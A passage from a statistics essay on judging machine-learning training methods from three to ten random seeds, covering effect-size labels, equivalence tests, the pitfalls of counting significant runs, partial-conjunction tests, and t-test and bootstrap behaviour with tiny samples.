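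Reaching the threshold again in a repeat of the study with five new seeds is also weak evidence of an effect. If the true d is 0.2, the repeat has a 51% chance of finding a d of at least 0.2 in the correct direction. If there is no effect, it still has a 34% chance of reaching 0.2 in a given direction.

More runs would fix this, but far more than five are needed. The false-alarm rate of |d| ≥ 0.2 falls to 5% only at about 99 pairs. Detecting a true paired d of 0.2 with 80% power requires about 199 paired seeds, or 398 trained models. Without pairing, Cohen gives 393 runs per group, or 786 models. Even a true d of 0.8 requires 26 runs per group.

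### The unit decides the label

By Cohen's bands, the invented gain of 0.016 is large across seeds (d = 1.2) and below small across examples (d = 0.08). Cohen's highest band is "large", but later lists add higher ones. Cragun, for instance, gives 1.20 as "very large" and 2.00 as "huge". The effect across seeds is therefore "very large" on Cragun's list, but Hedges' correction for small samples lowers it to "large".

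Both calculations are correct. The d of 1.2 describes how consistently method B beats method A across training runs. The d of 0.08 measures the average gain relative to the variation from one film review to the next. If the differences across reviews were normally distributed, method B would score higher on about 53% of reviews.

Cohen illustrated his bands with differences between people. A d of 0.2 is about the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and a d of 0.8 is the difference between 13- and 18-year-olds. Readers know from experience how much girls of the same age vary in height, but few have a comparable sense of how much comprehensiveness varies between training seeds.

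Seed variation also depends on the experimental setup. If a researcher started all runs from the same pre-trained model and the SD of the differences fell from 0.0133 to 0.00133, the gain of 0.016 would have a d of 12 instead of 1.2, even though the explanations would be no better. Likewise, a gain of only 0.001 with an SD of 0.0005 has a d of 2, which is "huge" on the extended scale.

Cohen knew that better control raises d. In an example from his handbook, boys and girls differ by 4 points on a test with an SD of 16, so d is 0.25. Comparing brothers with their own sisters removes the variation between families and raises d to 0.33. The higher d is useful for planning a study, because the effect is easier to detect in the second design, but it is a poor reason to call the effect bigger, since the difference is still 4 points.

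Expectations about effect sizes from psychology may not apply to training runs either. Funder and Ozer suspect that a correlation of 0.40 or more in psychological research, equivalent to a d of about 0.87, is a gross overestimate. Training runs on identical data can differ much less than people do, so a far larger d across seeds may be real and still describe a tiny gain.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *MAT-Cell*, report some of the most extreme values of d. Their system prompts several language-model agents to identify cell types from gene activity, and they compare it with simpler prompting methods over 30 random seeds. These seeds vary the model's answers, not its training, but d is calculated the same way. In one comparison on mouse cells, d is 59.38. Accuracy rose substantially, from 0.387 to 0.825, but d is that large mostly because accuracy varied so little between repetitions.

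The label can change with how d is calculated. In the same study, a smaller accuracy gain of 0.031 on human cells, over a simpler method running on GPT-4.1, has a reported d of 3.21, which Yang and colleagues call "very large". Their paired t-test for that comparison gives t = 3.12 with 29 degrees of freedom, or 30 pairs, so paired d is 3.12 / √30 = 0.57, which is only "medium".

Pairing can't explain a gap this large. A d of 3.21 implies a pooled SD of 0.031 / 3.21 = 0.0097. The SD of the differences between paired scores can be at most twice the pooled SD, or 0.019, whatever their correlation, but the t-test implies 0.054. The two results therefore can't both describe the same 30 pairs of accuracies. A reader who saw only the word "large" couldn't detect this inconsistency.

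### A "large" effect from three seeds

In the hand-detection study, Bhardwaj and colleagues call |d| below 0.2 negligible, about 0.5 medium, about 0.8 large and above 1.2 very large. They credit the whole scale to Cohen, who never used the label "very large".

The paper's main comparison is between detectors trained only on real photographs and detectors trained first on a mixture of real and generated images, then on real ones. The second method raised the detection score from 0.867 to 0.954, and the paper calls this gain of 0.087 a large effect because d is 2.06.

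The data don't establish that the effect is large. With three pairs, a d of 2.06 corresponds to t = 3.57 and a standard error of 0.024. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean, so the true gain could be anywhere from −0.018 to 0.192. The interval for the true d runs from about −0.1 to 4.2, which covers every label on the scale.

This d also depends heavily on the baseline. The baseline's scores had an SD of 0.036 over the three seeds, compared with 0.004 for the new recipe, so most of the variation in the differences comes from the baseline. A steadier baseline with the same average would have produced a larger d, but the gain would still have been 0.087. The best argument for the new recipe is the gain itself, which would matter in a safety system if it held over more seeds.

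The 0.2 threshold excludes none of the 16 comparisons that Bhardwaj and colleagues make, because every |d| is at least 0.20 as printed. Twelve have |d| above 0.8, but only five of the 16 have p below 0.05. Two comparisons with |d| = 0.20, the smallest value, have p-values of 0.77 and 0.76.

### Where the threshold is useful

The threshold works best when the sample is so large that even trivial differences become significant. Suppose a researcher scores one pair of trained models on 100,000 reviews and finds a gain of 0.002. With an SD of 0.19 over reviews, the standard error is 0.0006 and p is below 0.001, but d across examples is only 0.01, estimated precisely. By applying a cut-off of 0.2, the researcher would avoid presenting a very small shift as an important result.

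For a single pair of models with a gain of 0.016, even 1,000 examples are enough to show that the effect is below 0.2, Cohen's value for a small effect. The 95% interval for d across examples runs from about 0.02 to 0.15. The effect may not be below 0.2 for models trained with other seeds.

An effect below 0.2 may still matter. Funder and Ozer argue that a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of 0.1, explains very little about a single event but can have consequences as events accumulate, as might happen with an explanation tool that people consult a million times. Primbs and colleagues (2022) worry that this kind of argument could be used to justify any small effect, and want researchers to judge effect sizes in relative terms. For an explanation score, the argument needs some evidence that a slightly higher score helps users at all, because otherwise there is no benefit to accumulate.

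### A d below 0.2 does not show absence

Researchers sometimes treat |d| < 0.2 as evidence that two methods are equally good. With five pairs, |d| falls below 0.2 in 32% of studies when there is no effect and in 18% when the true d is 0.5. An observed |d| below 0.2 is therefore less than twice as likely under no effect as under a medium one.

In the hand-detection study, for example, the new recipe scored 0.006 lower than the baseline on a stricter version of the detection score, with d = −0.20. Bhardwaj and colleagues first call the difference "statistically indistinguishable from zero", which is accurate. In their conclusion, they write that the recipe gained on the main score "without sacrificing strict-IoU performance". But the 95% interval for the difference on the stricter score runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.07, and a loss of 0.08 would almost cancel the 0.087 gain on the main score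 if the two scores were equally important.

Cohen describes a review of 54 articles from a 1984 psychology journal, in which seven studies mistakenly took a nonsignificant result as confirmation that there was no effect. Those tests had a median power of 0.25 to detect a medium effect.

### Testing against a difference that matters

A better approach starts with the smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that would matter, measured in the metric's own units. The researcher has to choose it before seeing the results. For comprehensiveness, the choice could depend on the gap between existing methods and random words, or on how much extra training time method B needs. Suppose the researcher in the invented experiment would ignore any difference smaller than 0.01, which is one percentage point of the model's confidence.

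An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out a difference of 0.01 or more in either direction. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided t-tests, one against −0.01 and one against 0.01. The researcher can call the methods equivalent only if both tests give p below 0.05. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.01 and 0.01.

The opposite claim, that method B is better by more than 0.01, calls for a minimum-effect test. The textbook *Statistical Power Analysis*, which is not Cohen's handbook, covers such tests alongside ordinary tests against zero. For the five paired seeds, the mean difference is 0.016 and the standard error is 0.00594:

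| Claim | Calculation | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| B is not worse than A by 0.01 or more | (0.016 + 0.01) / 0.00594 = 4.38 | 0.006 |
| B is not better than A by 0.01 or more | (0.016 − 0.01) / 0.00594 = 1.01 | 0.82 |
| B is better than A by more than 0.01 | (0.016 − 0.01) / 0.00594 = 1.01 | 0.18 |

The 90% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.029, so switching to method B is unlikely to reduce comprehensiveness by as much as 0.01. This conclusion is more useful than "very large effect", and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether B is safe to adopt. The data don't show that the methods are equivalent or that the gain is big enough to matter.

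Five seeds are too few to demonstrate equivalence in this example. With an SD of 0.0133, the 90% interval extends 0.0127 either side of the mean, so even an observed difference of zero would fail the test. The interval is narrow enough only with seven or more pairs. If the methods are truly identical, the researcher needs about 17 pairs for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

In his handbook, Cohen similarly suggested choosing a value so small that it is negligible in context, then collecting enough data to detect it with high power. He calculated that detecting a correlation of 0.10, about the same as a d of 0.2, with 95% power requires 1,294 cases.

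Setting the margin at 0.2 seed SDs would make the smallest difference that matters depend on how noisy training is rather than on what anyone needs from the explanations. In the invented data, the margin would be 0.0027, and demonstrating equivalence would take more than 200 pairs. The margin would also be uncertain, because five runs are compatible with a true seed SD anywhere from 0.008 to 0.038, which would put the margin anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.0076.

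## Counting significant runs

A significance count, such as "4 of 5 runs significant", doesn't require estimating a seed SD from five numbers. But because it leaves out the variation between seeds, it can't show whether the training method is better or these few models just happen to differ. In the invented data, four of the five runs are significant, yet the across-seed t-test gives p = 0.054.

### What a per-run test establishes

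A per-run test supports a conclusion about two trained models, not about the methods that produced them, because each observed difference has three parts:

observed difference = average over all seeds + effect of this seed + sampling error

The test compares the observed difference with sampling error alone, so the result can be significant because method B is better on average or because B happened to do better with this particular seed.

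Brain-imaging researchers faced the same problem with people instead of seeds. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) describes how the field moved from fixed-effects analysis, which ignores variation between people, to random-effects analysis, which treats the people scanned as a sample from a population. Only random-effects analysis supports a conclusion about people outside the study. A per-run test is a fixed-effects analysis of one pair of models, and counting the significant results from five such tests is not a random-effects analysis.

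### Many significant runs, no average difference

Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but the true difference between paired models varies from seed to seed with an SD of 0.02. Each run measures the difference on 1,000 test examples, with a standard error of 0.005. A run is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 × 0.005 = 0.0098 in either direction.

The observed differences vary because of both the seeds and the sampling, so their SD is √(0.02² + 0.005²) = 0.0206. The cut-off of 0.0098 is less than half of that. In a normal distribution, 63% of values lie further from the mean, so about 63% of runs will be significant even though neither method is better. In general,

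share of significant runs = 2 × Φ( −1.96 / √(1 + (seed SD / SE)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the seed SD is that of the true differences.

If the sampling errors in different runs are independent, three or more of five runs will be significant 74% of the time. Requiring at least three significant runs to favour the same method lowers this to 37%, which is more than seven times the usual 5% error rate.

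A larger test set makes the problem worse:

| Test examples | SE of each run | Significant runs | Three or more of five significant | Three or more significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.010 | 38% | 28% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| 4,000 | 0.0025 | 81% | 95% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 96% | 99.9% | 93% |

With enough test examples, almost every run is significant, because two separately trained models are almost never exactly equal. If all five runs are significant, at least three must favour the same method. An across-seed t-test on the same data would have a 5% error rate in every row of the table.

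In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) simulated an experiment of this kind with 50 people whose true effects averaged zero. With 500 trials per person, 32 of the 50 individual tests were significant, close to the two-thirds that the formula predicts. The t-test on the 50 averages found no evidence of an average effect.

Ince and colleagues argue that the 32 significant tests strongly support real effects in many individuals, some positive and some negative, which a test of the average would miss. This is a good argument when the subjects are people, since a drug that helps half of its users and harms the other half differs from a drug that does nothing. It can apply to training runs too, if the question is whether the choice of method changes individual models. But a paper that reports "4 of 5 runs significant" usually claims that one method gives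 better explanations, which is a claim about the average.

The t-test is a sound alternative here because B − A can be negative. Allefeld and colleagues show that it loses this advantage for quantities whose true value can't fall below the no-effect level. If such a quantity averages zero over the population, it must be zero for everyone, so a significant t-test shows only that someone has an effect. The same applies to the distance between two explanations, which can't be negative. Testing whether the average distance over five seeds exceeds zero would establish little more than a count does.

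### Few significant runs, a real difference

Counts can also hide a real effect. Suppose method B is better by exactly the same amount on every seed, but each per-run test has only 40% power. The number of significant runs out of five then follows a binomial distribution:

| Significant runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 26% | 35% | 23% | 8% | 1% |

The most likely result is "2 of 5", which suggests that the method works on some seeds and fails on others, even though the true difference is the same in all five. A researcher who requires a majority of the runs to be significant would detect the effect only 32% of the time. If the sampling errors are independent, a paired t-test on the five differences would detect it about 81% of the time, because it uses the sizes of all five differences, including those that were not significant on their own.

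The same problem is well known from literature reviews, where the practice is called vote counting. Hedges and Olkin (1980), in *Vote-Counting Methods in Research Synthesis*, examined reviews that declared a treatment effective if a large share of studies had found a significant benefit. Viechtbauer (2016), in slides for a talk on meta-analysis, summarises their later finding that if the studies have low power, vote counting fails to find a true effect as the number of studies grows.

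As the number of runs grows, the share of significant results tends to get closer to the power of a single test. With 40% power, the chance that most runs are significant falls from 32% with five runs to 15% with 25 and about 2% with 101. More runs would normally help a researcher find an effect, but with power this low, requiring most runs to be significant makes the researcher more likely to miss a real effect as runs are added.

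When the methods are equally good, the effect of adding runs depends on whether the researcher counts by direction. In the earlier example with 63% of runs significant, the chance that most runs are significant rises from 74% with five runs to 92% with 25. The chance that most runs significantly favor the same method falls from 37% to 6%. Counting by direction therefore solves much of the problem in large studies, but five runs are too few for this to work well.

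McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for medical reviews, call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable". They describe two studies with identical effects, but only the larger study reaches significance, so a count records one success and one failure. They also warn that people count votes this way without realising it when they write phrases such as "3 of 10 studies showed improvement".

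One objection to counting significant results is that it gives every study the same weight, whatever its size. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example with two significant studies of 50 people in total and a third study of 550 people that found an effect close to zero. This objection matters less for training runs, because runs scored on the same number of examples don't have this imbalance.

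### How the count changes with the test set

Seed 2 in the invented data is barely significant, with z = 2.0. If the standard error were 0.0062 instead of 0.006, z would be 1.94 and the paper would report "3 of 5". About 40 fewer test examples would put this run on the borderline. If the true difference between these two models is the observed 0.012, scoring them again on 1,000 new reviews would give a significant result only about 52% of the time.

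Seed 2 counts as significant and seed 4 does not, but the evidence that they differ from each other is weak. Their differences are 0.012 and −0.004, a gap of 0.016. If their sampling errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.0085, which gives p = 0.06.

If the five observed differences stayed as they are and only the number of test examples changed, the count could take any value from 0 to 5:

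| Test examples | SE of each run | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0190 | 0 of 5 |
| 200 | 0.0134 | 1 of 5 |
| 400 | 0.0095 | 2 of 5 |
| 900 | 0.0063 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0060 | 4 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 5 of 5, one of them in favour of method A |

The mean difference and the across-seed p-value are the same in every row. With 10,000 examples, readers could take "5 of 5 significant" to mean that all five runs favored method B, even though method A won on seed 4.

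How strongly the count supports method B also depends on the spread between seeds. If the methods were equally good and the observed differences had a true SD of 0.0133, about 1% of studies would find four or more significant runs in the same direction. If the true SD were 0.038, the top of the 95% interval from five runs, 14% would. A reader who sees only "4 of 5" can't tell which SD is closer to the truth.

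### The binomial test and shared test sets

A count can have its own p-value. If no pair of models truly differs, each per-run test has a 5% chance of being significant, and if the tests are independent, the number of significant runs follows a binomial distribution:

| Significant runs out of five, at least | Probability if no pair differs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% |

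Ince and colleagues use these probabilities to argue for studies with few participants and many trials, but they misstate two of them. They give 0.0012 for two significant participants out of five and 0.00003 for three, which are actually the probabilities of at least three and at least four. The correct value for two is 0.023, which is weaker evidence than the p = 0.008 from the 50-person study they compare it with. Three out of five, with a probability of 0.0012, would still be stronger evidence than that study.

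These small probabilities are calculated under the global null hypothesis that no pair of models differs. Rejecting it shows only that at least one pair differs, which is already expected when two models are trained separately.

Independence is also doubtful, because researchers usually score all five runs on the same test set. If that set happens to contain many reviews that suit method B's explanations, every run benefits. Language-model judges raise a similar problem when they share errors, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a formula for the effective number of votes:

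effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For five runs whose sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 5 / 3, or about 1.7. The probability of at least three significant runs when no pair differs then rises from 0.12% to about 1.5%. With a correlation of 1, all five tests would give the same result, and "5 of 5" would happen by chance 5% of the time.

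Drawing a new test set for each run would restore independence, but the number of significant runs would still not be evidence about the average over seeds.

### "At least k of n" as a testable claim

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) studied a similar habit in comparisons of two language-processing systems on many datasets. Papers often count the datasets with p below 0.05 and treat that as the number on which one system is better. In a simulation with 100 independent datasets and two equally good systems, this count was above zero, and therefore too high, 96% of the time, while the paper's formula for this probability gives 99.4%.

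The remedy they recommend is the partial-conjunction test, which Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller introduced in 2008. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than k of the n individual null hypotheses are false. Rejecting it supports the claim that at least k of the n effects are real. The simplest version sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, takes the k-th smallest, p(k), and computes

p for "at least k of n" = (n − k + 1) × p(k)

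The researcher starts with k = 1, increases k until the result exceeds 0.05, and reports the last k before that. The probability of reporting too high a number is then at most 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another, so this version is suitable for runs that share a test set.

When the tests are independent, another version uses all the p-values from the k-th upwards:

p for "at least k of n" = P( χ² ≥ −2 × Σ ln p(i) ), summing over i from k to n

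with 2(n − k + 1) degrees of freedom for the chi-square distribution. This version, based on Fisher's method for combining p-values, is often more powerful but can fail badly without independence. When Dror and colleagues made some of the 100 simulated datasets depend on one another, it gave too high a number 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the simpler test.

For the invented data, the simpler test gives:

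| Claim | From two-sided p-values | From one-sided p-values |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of the 5 pairs differ | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| At least 3 of the 5 pairs differ | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| At least 4 of the 5 pairs differ | 0.09 | 0.046 |
| All 5 pairs differ | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With two-sided tests, a result of "4 of 5 significant" supports the claim that at least 3 of these 5 pairs truly differ. A researcher who had committed in advance to testing only whether B is better would have just enough evidence to claim at least 4.

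The correction can be much larger. Dror and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of two sentiment classifiers on 12 combinations of training and test data, where each combination shared its test set with two others. Ten of the 12 comparisons were significant, but the partial-conjunction test supported a difference in at least six. At a significance level of 0.01, six comparisons were significant and the test supported a difference in at least two. For independent datasets, the Fisher version of the test sometimes gave a higher number than the plain count. When two grammar parsers were compared on seven types of text, only two differences were significant, but it supported a difference in at least five.

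Dror and colleagues' example on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) shows why the direction of a difference matters. They compared two taggers, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, on 23 languages and found 11 significant differences. The partial-conjunction test supported a difference on at least six languages, and a related procedure identified six on which, according to the paper, MIMICK was better. But in their published accuracies, MIMICK was better on only three of those six (Hungarian, Chinese and Czech) and worse on Tamil, Basque and Indonesian. Seven of the 11 significant differences favoured CHAR→TAG. The correction can't prevent this mistake if the p-values don't indicate which tagger was better.

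*A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021) warns that the standard way of testing many such claims at once can be extremely conservative. Its main example is genetics, where researchers look for associations that hold up in several studies. An explanation study that tested "at least 3 of 5 runs" separately for dozens of metrics could have the same problem.

A partial-conjunction test works well for languages because each one matters individually. Somebody may want to know, for example, that a tagger works on Hungarian. Individual seeds rarely matter in this way. They are useful as a sample of the models that a training method could produce, but "at least 3 of these 5" covers only the five pairs in the study. Even if two methods are equally good on average, at least three of five pairs will truly favour method B in half of all studies, provided no pair is exactly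 tied.

Four analyses of the same five seeds therefore give very different p-values:

| Analysis | Null hypothesis | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test of the count | No pair differs, and the tests are independent | 0.00003 |
| Partial-conjunction test for k = 3 | At most two of the five pairs differ | 0.014 |
| Paired t-test across seeds | The average difference over all seeds is zero | 0.054 |
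| Sign test across seeds | A new seed is equally likely to favour either method | 0.375 |

McKenzie and Brennan accept the sign test as a form of vote counting, because it counts the direction of each result and ignores significance. It is valid for the invented data but weak, since four wins and one loss would not be unusual by chance. The paired t-test is the most relevant of the four to the claim that B is the better method.

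### A benchmark that reports the share of tests passed

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports shares of significant tests on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, LATEC, compares 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Different metrics often rank the same method very differently. To measure how often the metrics agree, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks varied less between metrics than random ranks would. They used a one-sided Levene test, which compares variances, with a significance level of 0.1.

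They repeated the test for each combination of dataset and model architecture and reported the share of significant results for each explanation method. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods, including Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including Occlusion.

A share of 27% is well above the 10% that random ranks would produce, so even these four methods show some agreement. The other 73% of tests don't establish disagreement, because a test on the ranks from a few metrics can easily miss moderate agreement. High shares also need careful interpretation. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues suspect a common flaw: all three treat each pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels form a compact region.

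The benchmark's shares reflect how often metrics agree across datasets and architectures. Each combination has only one trained model, so the shares don't capture variation between training seeds.

### When a count is informative

A count of significant runs is useful when the question is how often a single trained model would show an effect. A company that plans to train its model only once may care more about its chance of getting a model with better explanations than about the average over all seeds.

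Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, call this proportion the prevalence of the effect, or its replication probability, and list deep neural networks among the things to which their method applies. Because some tests are significant by chance, they model the probability of a significant result as

P(significant) = prevalence + (1 − prevalence) × 0.05

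When four of five runs are significant, the best estimate of the prevalence is (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.79. The same count supports a lower bound of 0.25.

This prevalence is the share of models that would pass this particular test, which depends on the size of the test set. Ince, Kay and Schyns see an advantage in tying the result to a specific experiment. They also argue that prevalence avoids a drawback of large samples, in which tiny average effects become significant. That is true when the number of participants grows but not when the number of trials does. In brain imaging, extra trials require more time in the scanner. In machine learning, test examples take little effort to add compared with training runs, so tiny differences within individual models can easily become significant.

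Counting effects above a chosen size, instead of significant effects, partly solves this problem, as Ince and colleagues also describe. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.01, method B exceeded it on four of the five seeds. A larger test set would make each of these five classifications more reliable without lowering the difference needed to count.

Their strongest argument for counting is that every participant is a replication. A researcher who keeps trying new analyses on pure noise needs about 20 attempts to get one significant average, but about 400 to get significant results in two chosen participants and 8,000 in three. Counting training runs gives the same protection against false positives only if the test errors are independent and no pair of models truly differs. In the example where the seed SD is 0.02, a researcher would find three significant runs in the same direction on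 the first attempt in 37% of studies.

A count is safer when the effect is much larger than the variation between seeds, as it often is in comparisons with random explanations. For example, the DFKI catalogue describes studies that test whether the concepts found in a model carry more information than randomly chosen concepts. "Better than random in 5 of 5 runs" is a reasonable basic check on an explanation method, though it doesn't help readers choose between two methods that both pass.

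A useful count includes the direction of the differences and the individual results. For example, if B was significantly better on four seeds and slightly worse on one, reporting this with the five differences (0.031, 0.012, 0.024, 0.017 and −0.004) lets a reader see that one of the four significant results was marginal, and calculate the across-seed test.

Even then, five runs give only a rough idea of the proportion. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every proportion that the observed count doesn't reject. For 4 of 5, the lower limit is the proportion at which four or more significant runs would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the proportion at which four or fewer would:

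| Count | Exact 95% interval for the proportion of significant runs |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

McKenzie and Brennan suggest the Wilson interval for proportions, which is somewhat narrower. For 4 significant runs out of 5, it is 38% to 96%. These intervals assume independent runs, so they don't include the uncertainty that a shared test set adds.

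Comparing two counts is even harder. Suppose two explanation methods are tested on separately trained models, and one beats random words in 4 of 5 runs while the other does so in 2 of 5. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives p = 0.52. With five runs per method, p falls below 0.05 only if the counts differ by at least four, such as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5. With three runs per method, even 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 gives p = 0.10.

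## What simulations and large sets of runs show about conclusions from three to ten

Most of the error rates given so far come from formulas that assume normally distributed scores. Researchers can check these formulas by simulating experiments in which they set the true difference, or by training the same model dozens of times and seeing how often a handful of those runs lead to the right conclusion. Much of this work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards and results often vary widely between seeds. None of the studies below scored explanations.

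### A difference missed with five seeds and found with ten

In 2018, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of a learning algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. One adds random noise to the program's actions during training, and the other adds it to the network's weights. With five seeds each, the average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. Colas and colleagues calculated that, if the observed difference and standard deviations were the true ones, the test would have a 51% chance of missing the difference with five seeds per version and a 19% chance with ten. With ten seeds each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and they report p = 0.0037.

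The printed means and SDs actually give p = 0.011, which leads to the same conclusion. Pooled d hardly changed between the two experiments (1.17 and 1.27), so the lower p-value comes almost entirely from the extra runs. The 51% and 19% are for a one-tailed test. For the two-sided test that gave p = 0.1, the chance of missing the difference is about 64% with five seeds and 31% with ten.

Using a five-run pilot to decide how many runs an experiment needs is also risky. In another example from Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.9 SDs takes 17 runs per algorithm, but a researcher whose pilot understated the SD by 40% would plan only 7. If scores are normally distributed, about one five-run pilot in six understates the SD by at least that much. Colas and colleagues recommend 20 runs for the pilot alone, which isn't possible for a researcher limited to five.

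The false alarm mentioned earlier (p = 0.031) came from the same study, where the two "algorithms" were identical code run with different seeds. To estimate how often such false alarms happen, the study repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap interval about 10% of the time. These rates are approximate because every split reuses the same 42 runs.

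### The t-test with two to five observations

Some textbooks advise against t-tests on very small samples. William Gosset, who published as "Student", designed the test for exactly that purpose, and checked it on body measurements of 3,000 criminals, which he divided at random into 750 samples of four. A modern check comes from de Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, with 100,000 simulated experiments per setting. For normally distributed data with no true difference, about 5% of tests were significant at every sample size, even two. The power was as follows:

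| True d | Three differences | Five differences | Two groups of three | Two groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 40% | 16% | 29% |
| 2 | 47% | 91% | 46% | 79% |
| 3 | 75% | 99.8% | 78% | 98.5% |

The first two columns of results apply to paired seeds, because a paired t-test is a one-sample test on the differences. De Winter concludes that the t-test is acceptable when the researcher expects a large effect. He considers three observations per group safe when the true d is at least 6. Effects that large are rare in psychology but may be common in engineering, where measurements vary less.

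Even when a test has the correct false-positive rate, its significant results are less likely to reflect real differences when samples are small. If half of all tested differences are real, each with a true d of 1, de Winter calculates that 65% of significant results reflect a real difference when each group has two observations, compared with 95% when each has 100. The same calculation gives 76% for groups of three and 85% for groups of five.

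The test can also be unreliable when its assumptions don't hold. With three values from a strongly skewed distribution, the one-sample test had a false-positive rate of 15.3%, and with 15 values the rate was still 13.9%. If both methods have equally skewed scores, the skew cancels out in the paired differences. The problem is greater when only one method occasionally fails in training.

Unequal group sizes can be worse. When de Winter compared five observations from one population with two from a population whose SD was four times as large, the ordinary t-test had a false-positive rate of 27%, and Welch's test 10%. A researcher who trains a quick-to-train baseline five times and a slow, unstable method twice would be in this position.

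Converting the scores to ranks doesn't solve the problem. With three observations per group, a t-test on ranks was significant 9.9% of the time when there was no difference. This happens because one group has the top three ranks in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10%, but the t-test gives p = 0.021 for both.

Researchers disagree about Welch's test. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), a follow-up to the 2018 study, recommends it as the most robust option, while de Winter generally advises against it because it has less power. With five runs per group and a true d of 2, the difference in power is small (77% for Welch's test and 79% for the ordinary t-test). With three runs per group, it is larger (37% and 46%). But when one group's SD was four times the other's, also with three runs per group, the false-positive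 rate was 8.3% for the ordinary test and 5.5% for Welch's. For separate groups of equal size, Welch's test is the safer default.

The follow-up also used 192 real runs of each of two algorithms, which differed by 0.93 SDs. Colas and colleagues write that 10 to 15 runs per algorithm are enough to detect this difference with 80% power, but that looks too low. Their simulations of a slightly larger difference (1 SD) gave 56% power with 10 runs and 87% with 20, and a standard power calculation for 0.93 SDs gives about 20 runs per algorithm.

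### What a bootstrap does with three values

To get a percentile bootstrap interval for a mean, a researcher randomly draws n values from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and records their mean. After many repetitions, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded means. With very few runs, the researcher can list every possible resample instead of drawing at random. There are nⁿ of them, all equally likely, and *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) uses this fact to calculate exactly how such intervals perform.

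Three values can be resampled with replacement in 27 equally likely ways. One of these draws the lowest value three times, with a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is the lowest value. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the highest. The "95% interval" is therefore the range of the three values.

This range misses the centre of a symmetric distribution when all three values fall on the same side of it, which happens 2 times in 8. Coverage is therefore 75%, and the false-positive rate is 25% instead of 5%. For the first three seeds in the invented data, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.012 to 0.031 and the t-interval from −0.0015 to 0.046.

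Five values have 3,125 possible bootstrap resamples. For the invented differences, the bootstrap interval is 0.005 to 0.025, while the t-interval is −0.0005 to 0.0325. Only the bootstrap interval excludes zero, so a researcher who preferred it could report a clear improvement. But if the differences are normally distributed, a bootstrap interval from five of them covers the true mean only about 84% of the time.

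The bootstrap interval is too narrow partly because the resampled means vary too little. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the example of a welfare-cheating survey that sampled two people from each group, where a bootstrap would have understated the standard error by a factor of √(1/2). For n runs the factor is √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.82 for three runs and 0.89 for five. The bootstrap also doesn't allow for the uncertainty of an SD estimated from so few values, as the t-distribution does with its larger multipliers. The paper warns that extra resamples can't make up for a small sample, and suggests that for the very smallest samples it may be better to assume a particular kind of distribution.

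In simulations by Colas and colleagues with three runs per group and a true d of 0.5, the bootstrap detected a difference 23% of the time and the t-test 7%. The bootstrap seems more sensitive here only because it also reports far more differences that don't exist. In their 2018 tutorial, they advised against using it with fewer than 20 runs, and in the follow-up they raised the minimum to 50.

In the extreme case where five of five runs are significant, every bootstrap resample also contains five significant runs, so the interval for the proportion is 100% to 100%. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the coverage of such an interval falls to zero as the true proportion approaches 0 or 1, whatever the sample size.

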